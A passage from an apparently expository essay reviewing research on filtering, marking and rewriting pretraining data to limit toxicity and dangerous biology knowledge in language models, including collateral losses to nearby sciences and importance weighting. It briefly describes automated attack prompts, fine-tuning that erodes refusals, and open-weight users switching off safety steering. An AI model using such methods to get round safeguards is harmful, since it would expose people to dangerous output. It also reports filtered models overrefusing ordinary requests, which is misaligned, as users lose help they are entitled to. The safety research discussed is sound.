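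Token filtering made correct written answers to common health questions 10 to 20 times rarer. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. The document-filtered model tried to distinguish a cold from Covid by whether the temperature was below 40°F or 70°F. Neither answer contained an "I don't know". A developer who removes a subject to prevent misuse may therefore also have to stop the model from giving confident but false answers to innocent questions about it.

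Token filtering also needs accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing more tokens, but Rathi and Radford found that this worsened performance across the board. Token filtering lets a developer choose more precisely which text to remove, provided that the classifier can tell harmful tokens from harmless ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will remove less text.

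### Learning to recognise toxicity

Toxic text may be worth keeping because a model can learn from it to recognize toxicity. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested this by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 made without its usual word-list filter. They removed documents that scored above various thresholds on Perspective API, as DeepMind had done. They then trained each model further to detect hate speech and other offensive text.

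Models pretrained on more heavily filtered data wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising toxic text. Further training did not make up for the documents they had missed. The best detector on every dataset was a model pretrained on data from an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

The same models also lost ground on questions unrelated to toxicity:

| Documents removed | Data left | Average change in question answering (%) |
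|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7 |

Removing the 8% of data with the lowest toxicity scores improved the average, so the losses can't be due only to having less data, which Longpre and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation. Documents with high toxicity scores were also longer and had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores. Books had the most toxic and sexual content of any source in the Pile, presumably because novels contain swearing and sex, but they also had high quality scores. A toxicity filter can therefore remove a lot of well-written prose.

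When the team removed books from the Pile, toxic generation fell by 6.2% and the model's ability to identify toxicity fell by only 1.3%. On one detection test, accuracy dropped from 90.7% to 89.9%. That loss matters to a company building a content moderator, but it might not matter to one that wants a polite chatbot.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, make a stronger claim, which is that toxic pretraining data can make the finished model less toxic. They reason that a network represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity, and that it has more concepts to represent than dimensions to put them in, so some directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept $i$ as

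$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length one that points in the concept's direction. A value of 0 means that the concept overlaps with no other, and a value of 1 means that it shares its direction with another concept. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of them reduced the difference. If toxicity is rare in a corpus, its direction may overlap with something harmless, and suppressing one would then damage the other.

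To test this in a language model, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse. They then tried to make each model less toxic by adding an instruction to be respectful, by steering (shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity), or by training it further. One kind of further training, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the toxicity of the models' continuations on a scale of 0 to 100, and their loss on ordinary web text, where a rise indicates damage to general ability.

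| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Supervised training | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

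Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the treatments it was less toxic. Weak steering reduced its toxicity more than strong steering reduced the clean model's, and did much less damage. Raising the share of 4chan text above about 10% made the steered models more toxic again.

The results fit the proposed explanation less well. If toxicity had become less entangled with other concepts, steering should have done less harm to general ability. Instead, medium steering raised the loss by 0.23 in the model with 4chan data and by 0.12 in the clean one. The toxic data seems to have made steering more powerful, so that weaker steering was enough, without reducing the harm done at a given strength.

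Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts optimized to elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the one trained on some toxic data. With only 200 prompts, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, so it is weak evidence that toxic data protects a model from attacks.

The experiment also adds far more toxic text than most filters would remove. Perspective scores less than 1% of C4 as more likely toxic than not, while the smallest addition of 4chan was 5%. The result suggests that a model needs some examples of toxicity, but not that an ordinary web corpus has too few. If the developer releases the weights, a user can turn off the steering and get a model more toxic than one trained without 4chan.

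### Marking harmful text

A developer can keep harmful text in the training data without wanting the model to imitate it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applies conditional training to pretraining. In this method, a classifier scores each sentence, and a special token before the sentence marks it as good or bad. The model learns to predict both kinds. When someone uses the model, the developer starts the text with the "good" token, and the model continues with the sort of text that followed that token in training.

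Korbak and colleagues trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens of ordinary text or code. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of generated text to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with normal training. The conditionally trained model was also slightly better than the normally trained one at predicting the last word of a passage, while a model trained without the most toxic documents was worse. They also tried multiplying each sentence's loss by a weight that fell as its toxicity rose, but this reduced toxicity only slightly and considerably damaged the model's abilities.

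Marking worked better when the team used it throughout pretraining than when they used it only for the last half or last tenth. It also had fewer side effects than filtering in two other experiments, one on personal information and one on code that breaks a style guide. However, filtering was better at preventing the badly styled code.

But marking does not remove collateral shift from what the model writes. Suppose a developer marks whole documents instead of sentences, and let $s(x)$ be 1 for documents marked good and 0 for the rest. The distribution of the good documents is then

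$$p(x\mid \text{good})=\frac{p(x)\,s(x)}{E[s]}=q(x)$$

A model that had learned the marks perfectly, and always started from "good", would write the same text as one trained on filtered data. If the classifier mistook African American English for abuse, the dialect would be equally rare in both models' output. But the marked model would have trained on the dialect, so it should understand users who write in it better than the filtered model would.

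For dangerous knowledge, it is a drawback that the model still learns from the text. A model trained on marked instructions for making a weapon learns the instructions, and someone with the weights could ask for them by starting the prompt with the "bad" token. Even without that token, Korbak and colleagues found that an automated attacker kept finding prompts that produced worse output. Models trained on marked text held up much better than normal ones, but their output was still getting worse after ten rounds.

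### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept harmful topics but had a language model rewrite the documents. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Pages scoring 1 to 3 became explanations with added context, such as lessons or conversations. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then short educational texts about why such requests are wrong.

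Rewriting can preserve a subject that a filter would remove. One page offered a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, surrounded by website menus. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was. It conveys more about the history than the original, but its opening exchanges don't mention Duluth or 1920. Rewriting also causes collateral shift, because it replaces the details and voices of many writers with the style of one language model.

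The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of pretraining data and taught all of them to refuse harmful requests. After this, nearly every attack failed, whatever the mixture. They then trained the models a little further on school mathematics, which can erode refusals, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
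|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The above plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The above plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The above plus markers on unsafe text | about 8% |

The marker method in the last row resembles conditional training. A special token appears at random points in unsafe passages, and during generation the system discards the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token. Adding the markers only after pretraining left the success rate at about 30%.

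Maini and colleagues conclude that training only on safe text makes a model less safe, because it never learns how to respond to harmful material. The second row supports this, but a five-point difference between two models could be partly due to chance. The last four rows show the value of adding new examples of good behaviour as much as that of keeping old material. Refusals and moral lessons might help a filtered model just as much, and a developer could write them without starting from harmful web pages.

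More importantly, the test measures how often a model complies, not how much harm its answers could do. A model that has never read about explosives might comply with a request for bomb-making instructions but produce nonsense. Compliance is most of the danger with insults or threats, since nearly any model can write them, but the danger of weapons instructions also depends on whether they work. Rewriting has the same difficulty, because it aims to preserve a page's facts, which is desirable for a page about lynching but undesirable for one about enhancing a virus.

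### Refusing an unfamiliar subject

The toxicity studies also raise a worry about filtering technical knowledge. A model that knows nothing about dangerous biology might not recognise a dangerous question well enough to refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests from the general dataset Alpaca, then testing them on new examples of both.

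The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but it did not refuse ordinary requests noticeably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model generalized badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Users would find such a model unhelpful on subjects unrelated to the filter, and tests of knowledge would not reveal the problem.

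This side effect partly depends on how the developer teaches refusal. In a second experiment, the models learned to refuse by producing a single special token instead of a sentence. The document-filtered model then refused few ordinary requests, though it still did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on health questions.

Rathi and Radford argue that recognising toxicity is a different task from recognising a technical subject. A model trained without toxic text has still seen nearly all the words in it, and has to learn which uses of them are abusive. But a model trained without medical text has barely seen terms such as "thrombus", so it can identify medical questions by their unfamiliar words. Linear probes on the models' internal activity support this, since filtered models were almost as good as unfiltered ones at telling medical tokens from non-medical ones, but much worse at telling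 neurology from infectious disease.

The explanation fits token removal, which makes medical words as unfamiliar as possible. It doesn't explain why document filtering led to worse refusals than no filtering, since the unfiltered model had seen every medical word and still learned the distinction. The contrast with toxicity also comes from separate studies with different models and tests. A more convincing experiment would start with one corpus, filter out toxic text for one model and technical text for another, and then train both to refuse in the same way.

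Still, the distinction gives developers a reason to filter toxic text and technical instructions differently. They have more to gain from keeping toxic text and marking it, because its harm lies in how a model uses common words. If they keep technical instructions, the model can learn the harmful facts that the filter was meant to exclude.

Dual-use subjects, which have both harmless and harmful applications, are harder. A model that cannot tell neurology from infectious disease can learn to refuse all medical questions, but will struggle to refuse questions about only one of the two fields. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filters are difficult to get right for such subjects. They suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users, such as vetted researchers. It could make the second by training the first further on the removed material,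 which would take less compute than a new pretraining run. The public model would still lack the harmless knowledge removed along with the target, but specialists who need that knowledge could get it from the fully capable model.

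## How far the loss reaches into nearby sciences

There is no clear boundary between dangerous virology and the ordinary biology related to it, so a filter meant to remove the first may also weaken a model's knowledge of the second. Researchers can't tell from broad benchmarks such as MMLU whether this happens, so they have tested the neighbouring subjects separately.

A filter can harm what a model learns about a neighbouring subject in two ways. It can remove documents about that subject by mistake, or it can remove target documents that also contain information about it. A medical article about diabetes, for example, also explains what insulin does in a healthy body. The text that remains gets a larger share of the training budget, which works against both effects.

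A rough formula combines the three. Suppose a subject has $n$ documents of its own and the target has $m$, and each target document is worth a fraction $\tau$ of one of the subject's own for learning that subject. The filter removes the whole target, a fraction $f$ of the subject's documents and a fraction $r$ of the entire corpus. If the remaining text fills the gap evenly, the amount of useful training text for the subject is multiplied by

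$$\frac{(1-f)\,n}{(1-r)\,(n+\tau m)}$$

With a filter that removes 20% of the corpus, history has $f$ and $\tau$ close to zero, so it gets 1/0.8, or 1.25 times as much training. Now take a subject with as many documents as the target, and suppose the filter removes 30% of them and $\tau$ is 0.2. Its factor is 0.7/(0.8 × 1.2), or 0.73. The same filter can therefore improve a model's history and damage its biology. (The formula is too generous if the extra text only repeats documents that the model has already read several times.)

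*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in models with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia articles that Wikipedia's own classifier had sorted by topic. One filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, 3.7% of the text. A stricter filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Every model trained for the same number of steps.

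Both filters slightly improved the models on culture, geography and history. But the narrower filter made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment, even though it left the articles on those subjects in place. It also gave those articles about 4% more training, so the biology articles must have helped the model with these subjects more than the extra training did. The stricter filter made the model even worse at these subjects, as expected, but it also removed more of the model's knowledge of biology, because articles about medicine and chemistry contain a good deal of biology.

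Shilov and colleagues plot these losses as curves without printed values, so it is hard to tell how large the damage was. Each article also had only one label, so an article that was half biology and half medicine might have been removed along with the biology. In that case, some of the apparent spread is simply the loss of medical text.

### Removing medicine and keeping biology

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives more exact figures. It mainly studies a way of training a model against medical text, but it compares this method with filtering alone, and the models trained only on filtered data are a good test of how far the damage spreads. The models had between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters and learned from educational web pages. A classifier scored every page for medical content, and the researchers removed the highest-scoring pages until 20% of the tokens were gone.

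They counted human anatomy, human virology and drug research as medical, but not general biology, animal behaviour or non-medical genetics. The filter caught 99% of the medical documents in a test sample, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. If documents in both groups were of similar length, the filter removed non-medical text amounting to about 11% of the corpus. Much of that was probably biology, which a classifier would most easily confuse with medicine.

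To measure what the models knew, Glarou and Jaggi gave them exam questions without answer options and calculated the average loss per token on the correct answer. This measure suits small models, whose multiple-choice scores may be close to chance regardless of what they have learned. The biology test had 454 high-school and college questions from MMLU. The table gives the change in loss compared with an unfiltered model of the same size, for the document filter and a token filter like Rathi and Radford's.

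| Model size and filter | Medical questions | Biology questions | Biology ÷ medical | Other MMLU subjects | Retained web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million, documents | +1.39 | +0.49 | 0.35 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 224 million, documents | +1.24 | +0.30 | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 521 million, documents | +1.37 | +0.40 | 0.29 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| 1.03 billion, documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.35 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
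| 113 million, tokens | +2.39 | +0.80 | 0.33 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| 224 million, tokens | +2.47 | +0.61 | 0.25 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| 521 million, tokens | +2.61 | +0.72 | 0.28 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| 1.03 billion, tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.33 | +0.12 | +0.06 |

The document filter raised the loss on biology by between a quarter and a third as much as the loss on medicine, and hardly changed the loss on other subjects. In the largest model, the loss on biology rose by 0.44, which means the model gave each token of a correct biology answer about 36% less probability on average. For medical answers, the reduction was about 72%.

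Loss on the retained web text fell slightly because the filtered model trained only on pages that pass the filter, like those in the test, while the unfiltered model did a fifth of its training on pages that the filter removes. But the test leaves out everything the filter removed, including any biology removed by mistake, so the lower loss is no evidence that filtering left the model's knowledge of biology intact.

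The token filter hid 15% of tokens when training the smaller models and 20% for the largest. It did roughly twice as much damage as the document filter to both medicine and biology, so the ratio between them barely changed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that token filters did less harm to biology than document filters for the same effect on medicine. The two results are compatible because Glarou and Jaggi's filters were not equally strong. To match the token filter's effect on medicine, a document filter would have to remove far more than 20% of the corpus, and its damage to biology might then grow faster than its effect on medicine.

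The token filter also raised loss on the retained web text. Ordinary pages contain occasional medical words, and a model trained with placeholders instead of those words will predict them badly.

### Research papers give a different ratio

Glarou and Jaggi also measured loss on research writing. For biology they used abstracts from bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review, leaving out eight fields close to medicine, such as immunology and neuroscience. For medicine they used text from PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers. In the models with 113 million parameters, the filter, which targeted medicine, raised the loss on biology abstracts 1.29 or 1.41 times as much as it raised the loss on PubMed text, depending on the training algorithm.

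Most of the reversal seems to come from the medical results. In the two largest models, document filtering raised the loss by only 0.21 to 0.23 on PubMed, compared with about 1.3 on medical questions. A paper contains many ordinary words that a model can predict without knowing medicine, whereas the answer to an exam question is often just the specialised term. If the smallest model's loss on PubMed rose by a similar amount, its loss on biology abstracts rose by about 0.3, which is less than the 0.49 rise on biology questions.

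PubMed also covers subjects that the filter was not meant to remove, such as epidemiology and psychiatry, and these would dilute the medical figure. Abstracts are dense with technical terms, which would raise the biology figure. The two figures therefore don't establish that a medical filter hurts biology more than medicine. The ratio of "a quarter to a third" holds for textbook questions, but the share of the damage that falls on biology is probably higher for research writing.

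### Viral proteins and their relatives

A text filter makes too many mistakes to show how much a neighbouring subject depended on the one being filtered out. Proteins are easier to sort, because public databases record which organism each one comes from. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden ones from the rest of the chain. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and removed nested sets of proteins from the training data.

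| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Removing all viruses from the pretraining data changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) at any model size. In the largest model, it raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.173 nats.

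The team also compared the models' predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a protein. They scored the match by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and measured effects put the mutations in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For the largest model, the average score fell by 0.124 across 31 viral experiments and stayed about the same across 186 non-viral ones.

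The loss was uneven even within the target. The score for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, fell by 0.342 over six experiments, slightly more than half of the whole drop. The influenza family's score fell by only 0.018. The unfiltered model had also predicted retrovirus proteins better than those of any other family. Filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, and these models would have learned little about some viruses even without it.

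The average loss on non-viral proteins was stable, but loss could still have risen on those most similar to viral proteins. The widest filter removed about 1.9 million of these similar proteins, or 4% of all non-viral proteins. In a test on about 246,000 non-viral proteins, that filter raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss by 0.002 nats. If the similar proteins accounted for the whole increase, their loss rose by about 0.05 nats, a third of the 0.147 increase for viral proteins in the same test. Their loss could have risen even more if loss on the other non-viral proteins fell slightly.

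The narrower filters are the most direct test of whether the damage spreads, because they removed some virus families from the training data and left others in. In the 650-million-parameter models, Maiwald and colleagues found that loss rose mainly for the removed families and changed little for the rest. Loss did rise for a few of the remaining families, but most of these had few test sequences, so their averages are unreliable. The team suggests that restricting data on particular viruses would mainly affect what models learn about those viruses.

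This is encouraging, but a model can still learn about a protein from its relatives. The narrowest and widest filters both removed every protein from the families that infect humans. Yet on the human-infecting proteins from viruses not on official lists of dangerous pathogens, which make up most of the human-infecting set, the loss was 0.098 nats higher with the widest filter than with the narrowest. The model with the narrowest filter must have learned something about these proteins from the relatives that its filter left in. In another test, the team further trained the largest model with the widest filter on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins alone, and its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214.

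The damage most likely did not spread because the narrow filters removed so little. The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest. In the formula above, damage through shared knowledge depends on how $\tau m$ compares with $n$, where $\tau$ is the value of a target document to the neighbour, $m$ is the number of target documents, and $n$ is the number of the neighbour's own documents. A small target can therefore contribute little to what a model knows about its neighbours, even if they are closely related. Medicine makes up much more of an educational web corpus, so removing it can do more damage to biology. Distance from the target predicts damage fairly well, but the size of the target also matters.

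ESM3-open, another protein model, gives a similar result. Its developers left many viral proteins out of the training data, which substantially reduced its accuracy on viral mutations but had little effect on non-viral ones, according to Maiwald and colleagues.

Proteins are a favourable case for filtering because each database entry lists its organism, whereas an article on vaccine design may contain immunology, chemistry and a description of a dangerous virus in the same paragraph. Maiwald's team also trained only one model for each setting and stopped after 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original models of this design. The viral loss caused by filtering was still growing then, while the non-viral loss remained close to zero.

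### Whether larger models lose more

Filtering affects its target more in larger models. In the protein models, removing all viruses raised viral loss by 0.006 nats at 8 million parameters and by 0.173 at 3 billion. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, trained on general web text, code and scientific papers, plus small collections on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

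Roland and colleagues measure the effect of filtering with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means that the filtered model predicts text on a subject only as well as the unfiltered model did 60% of the way through its training. As the models grew, the ratio fell for the subjects that had been removed but stayed close to 1 for those that had been kept. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general patterns of language, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model also learns facts that only specialised documents contain, so it loses more when those documents are missing.

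But the subjects kept in these experiments were only distantly related to the ones removed. In the experiment on scale, the filtered model kept virology and lost cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, none of which overlaps much with virology. Each collection was also only about a quarter of a percent of the size of the general data. The result suggests that filtering still leaves knowledge of distant subjects intact as models grow, at least up to 5 billion parameters, but the experiment didn't test a closely related subject.

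Their explanation gives some reason to worry about closely related sciences. As a model grows, more of what it learns about immunology will be specialised, and some of that material may appear only in documents about dangerous viruses, so the gap in immunology could widen too. Glarou and Jaggi's biology results show no such trend, since the loss rose by 0.49 in their smallest model and 0.44 in their largest. However, their largest model is only nine times the size of their smallest, and they did one pretraining run at each size, so they could easily have missed a modest trend. Roland and colleagues warn that when harmful and useful abilities overlap heavily, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly with any method.

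### The disagreement about frontier models

The most pessimistic account comes from Anthropic, whose models are much larger. In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse there, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering was not the right way to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Removing only information directly about such weapons had relatively little effect on what the models could do, and broader filters had mixed results. Wei wrote that making the models truly unhelpful for weapons would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make them much less useful for science. Wei added that models increasingly use tools to look things up, so missing knowledge protects less than it used to.

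This result is fairly consistent with the one Chen and colleagues published at Anthropic the previous August, though it sounds like a reversal. The filter Chen's team chose left the model with two thirds of its advantage over guessing on weapons questions, and stricter filters mainly damaged its chemistry and biology. Chen's team wanted a useful reduction in risk, while Wei set a much higher standard by asking whether filtering could make a model useless to someone building a weapon.

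Narrow filters achieve little because information about a target also appears in documents that are mainly about something else, and a model needs only some of that information to learn the target. In one test by Roland and colleagues, half of the training data had no subject labels, so half of the documents that should have been removed stayed in. The filtered model still reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects, meaning it lost only 15% of its training progress on them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that filtering out a whole scientific domain can build more durable safeguards, while filtering out a niche scientific topic does not. If that is right, a developer may have to accept damage to nearby sciences to get much protection.

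O'Brien, whose experiments had gone well, replied that an account like Wei's needed more evidence. He asked how much dangerous ability had fallen compared with related harmless knowledge, and whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a more careful pipeline. He also asked whether the company had tried to repair any damage with further training on safe material, and whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

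Wei's post leaves most of these fair questions unanswered. It contains no figures, and its central claim about the harm to science is a prediction about a broader filter. Replacing the removed text with harmless biology, which O'Brien also asked about, could change the result considerably. But Anthropic has a commercial reason to want a cheap safeguard that works, so its decision to rely on other methods is some evidence that filtering worked less well than it had hoped.

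Outsiders have few ways to check how filtering affects a model's knowledge of nearby sciences. A researcher told Fortune magazine, in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic avoid revealing details of their pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. OpenAI has said that it reused GPT-4o's filters for weapons-related data when it trained an open-weight model, but that doesn't show how much ordinary biology the model lost as a result.

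Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument", for a somewhat different reason. Filtering fixes a model's abilities for every user, so a vaccine researcher gets the same ones as an anonymous stranger. Even a filter that never removed a harmless document would have this drawback, because some knowledge is useful to both.

### Textbook biology and expert work

The two sides may also have different users in mind. O'Brien said that his team's filtering did not notably lower scores on MMLU's biology questions, and took this as a sign that a filtered model could keep a college-level understanding of biology. That seems plausible, because a filter for dangerous virology will keep most pages on basic biology.

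Expert work depends much more on facts that few documents contain, such as which mutations let a particular virus escape an antibody. Filtering removes such facts as effectively as it removes weapons knowledge, so a model could lose many facts that specialists in neighbouring fields need but college exams don't test. Glarou and Jaggi's results on research abstracts suggest the same, though they measure how well a model predicts a text, not whether it could help someone plan an experiment.

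Access to tools would reduce this loss. O'Brien's team found that filtered models do well on research they can read, so a scientist whose model can search the literature may lose little. But someone seeking a weapon could use the same search. Wei's point about tools therefore weakens both the claim that filtering would make models much less useful for science and the claim that it would make them safe.

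O'Brien guessed that a filtered model might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate, and suggested that this would be enough for more than 99% of users. The rest could register for a second, fully capable model of the kind Rathi and Radford proposed. If his guess is roughly right, working life scientists, the people Wei was worried about, lose the most from the filtered model, and how much they lose depends on how easily they can get access to the second one.

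## Whether weights can stand in for removed material

If a filter removes harmless virology along with the dangerous kind, a developer can give the remaining virology more weight in training, as OpenAI did with images of women. This can restore virology's share of the training data, but it may not restore what the model would have learned from the missing documents, because those differ from the ones the filter keeps.

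### Why exact weights change nothing

If an ordinary threshold filter removes a fraction $r$ of the corpus, the exact importance weight $p(x)/q(x)$ is $1-r$ for every surviving item. Multiplying every loss by the same number doesn't change which model has the lowest loss. At most, it makes each training step slightly smaller. When Diesendruck and colleagues know their weights only up to a constant, they divide them by the total, which here would remove that effect too.

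Splitting the original average loss into two parts shows what is missing:

$$E_p[\ell]=(1-r)\,E[\ell\mid\text{kept}]+r\,E[\ell\mid\text{removed}]$$

The exact weights recover the first part, which the developer already had, but the second part depends only on the removed items. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) state the formal requirement that the training data give some probability to everything that has any in the target distribution. A threshold filter violates this requirement for everything it removes.

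Weights can only help if they ignore some of the detail that the filter used. Suppose the developer sorts items by broad features $\phi$, such as subject, and the filter removes a fraction $r_\phi$ of each group. Weighting each group back to its original size leaves an error in the average loss of

$$\sum_\phi p(\phi)\,r_\phi\,\Big(E[\ell\mid\phi,\text{kept}]-E[\ell\mid\phi,\text{removed}]\Big)$$

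The error is small if the filter removed little from each group, or if the kept and removed items in a group are alike. Finer groups make the items in each one more alike, but they push each group's removal rate towards 0 or 1. In the limit, every group is entirely kept or entirely removed, and the weights are constant again. This is why OpenAI wanted a weak classifier for its DALL·E 2 weights.

The classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is weak enough. If a filter removes a fraction $r$ of the images, even a perfect classifier tested on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets would be right only $(1+r)/2$ of the time, or 52.5% when the filter removes 5%. The other 95% of unfiltered images passed the filter, so nothing distinguishes them from images in the filtered dataset. A developer would learn more by checking how well the same features separate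 kept images from removed ones.

### Overlap and undercoverage

Overlap means that every kind of item to be represented has some chance of surviving the filter. Studies that compare people who received a treatment with people who did not rely on a similar condition. They have to assume that the recorded traits capture every relevant difference between the two groups, and that people with any given traits could have ended up in either group. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that recording more traits makes the first assumption more plausible but the second less so, because enough detail predicts almost perfectly who gets the treatment.

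Overlap also provably limits how accurately treatment can be predicted. If everyone's chance of treatment is between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, no classifier using the recorded traits can predict who was treated with accuracy above $1-\eta$, however many traits are recorded. If a hundred traits each add a little new information about who was treated, a classifier can combine them and exceed this limit, so overlap must have failed for some people.

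Overlap can hold even with many traits if treatment depends only on a short summary of them and people with the same summary may or may not be treated. A threshold filter has no such summary, because any summary that fully explains its decision also determines whether an item was kept, so a kept item and a removed item can never share one. A developer can therefore create overlap only by leaving out information that the filter used, and must then assume that this information doesn't matter for what the model should learn.

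Survey statisticians call a failure of overlap "undercoverage." Haziza and Beaumont (2017) note in *Construction of Weights in Surveys* that the standard weights require every member of the population to have some chance of selection, and that surveys often don't meet this requirement. A telephone survey, for example, can't reach people without telephones. Giving more weight to respondents of the same age and region as the people missed restores the age and region totals, but the sample still contains nobody without a telephone.

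When a group in the sample is empty, statisticians usually merge it with a similar group, whose answers then stand in for the missing ones. It is better to reach the missing units another way. Statistics Canada has only an incomplete list of film-production establishments, so it samples the list, contacts the companies that own the sampled establishments, and collects data on all their establishments, including those not on the list. The equivalent after filtering would be to find harmless documents on the missing subject in another source.

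### Missing for a reason

Weights can also fail when every group has some survivors. They work if data are missing at random, meaning that within each group the chance of being missing is unrelated to what the survey measures. Haziza and Beaumont give the example of an income survey that people with very low or very high incomes refuse to answer. Weighting by age and region doesn't solve this, because a 40-year-old who refuses probably has a different income from a 40-year-old who answers. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. They have methods for handling it but rarely use them, partly because they can't check an assumption about how income affects refusal without knowing the incomes of those who refused.

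A virology paper with a full laboratory protocol is more likely to be filtered out than a news report about the same virus, and it teaches a model different things. If the weights depend only on the subject, they replace the missing paper with extra weight on the news report.

A developer who still has the removed documents can measure how much they differ from the kept ones, and could apply the error formula above to a model trained on each version of the data, but these measurements don't replace the missing material. If the developer adds technical detail to the features, the groups with the most detail may have no kept documents to weight.

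### An example with 1,000 documents

A hypothetical corpus has 900 general documents, 60 on biology, 30 on harmless virology and 10 that are harmful. The filter keeps all 900 general documents, 54 of the 60 on biology and 6 of the 30 on harmless virology, and removes all 10 harmful ones. It removes 40 of the 1,000 documents, or 4%, so the exact weight of every surviving document is 0.96.

Weighting by subject instead gives each biology document a weight of 60/54, or 1.11, and each virology document a weight of 30/6, or 5. (These weights need labels that separate harmless virology from harmful. A classifier that saw only 40 virology documents before filtering and 6 afterwards would give each survivor a weight of 6.7, and harmless virology would take over the harmful documents' share.)

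Unequal weights make estimates less precise. The statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with an effective sample size, which the blog Healthcare Economist describes as the size of an equally weighted sample with about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{990^2}{900+66.7+150}\approx 878$$

The 960 remaining documents give estimates about as precise as 878 equally weighted ones would, a loss of only 9% in effective sample size. *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, by Kalton, Brick and Lê, expresses such a loss as a design effect. Here it is about 1.09, so the variance of an estimate is 9% higher than for a simple random sample of the same size.

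That figure is reassuring only because general documents dominate it. The six virology documents all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is still six. Weighting increases each document's influence on the model but adds no new virology material.

The six harmless virology documents that the filter kept are probably the least technical of the 30. Suppose 20 of the 30 were technical and 10 were written for general readers, and the filter kept one of the technical documents and five of the others. The table compares weighting by subject alone with weighting by both subject and technical detail.

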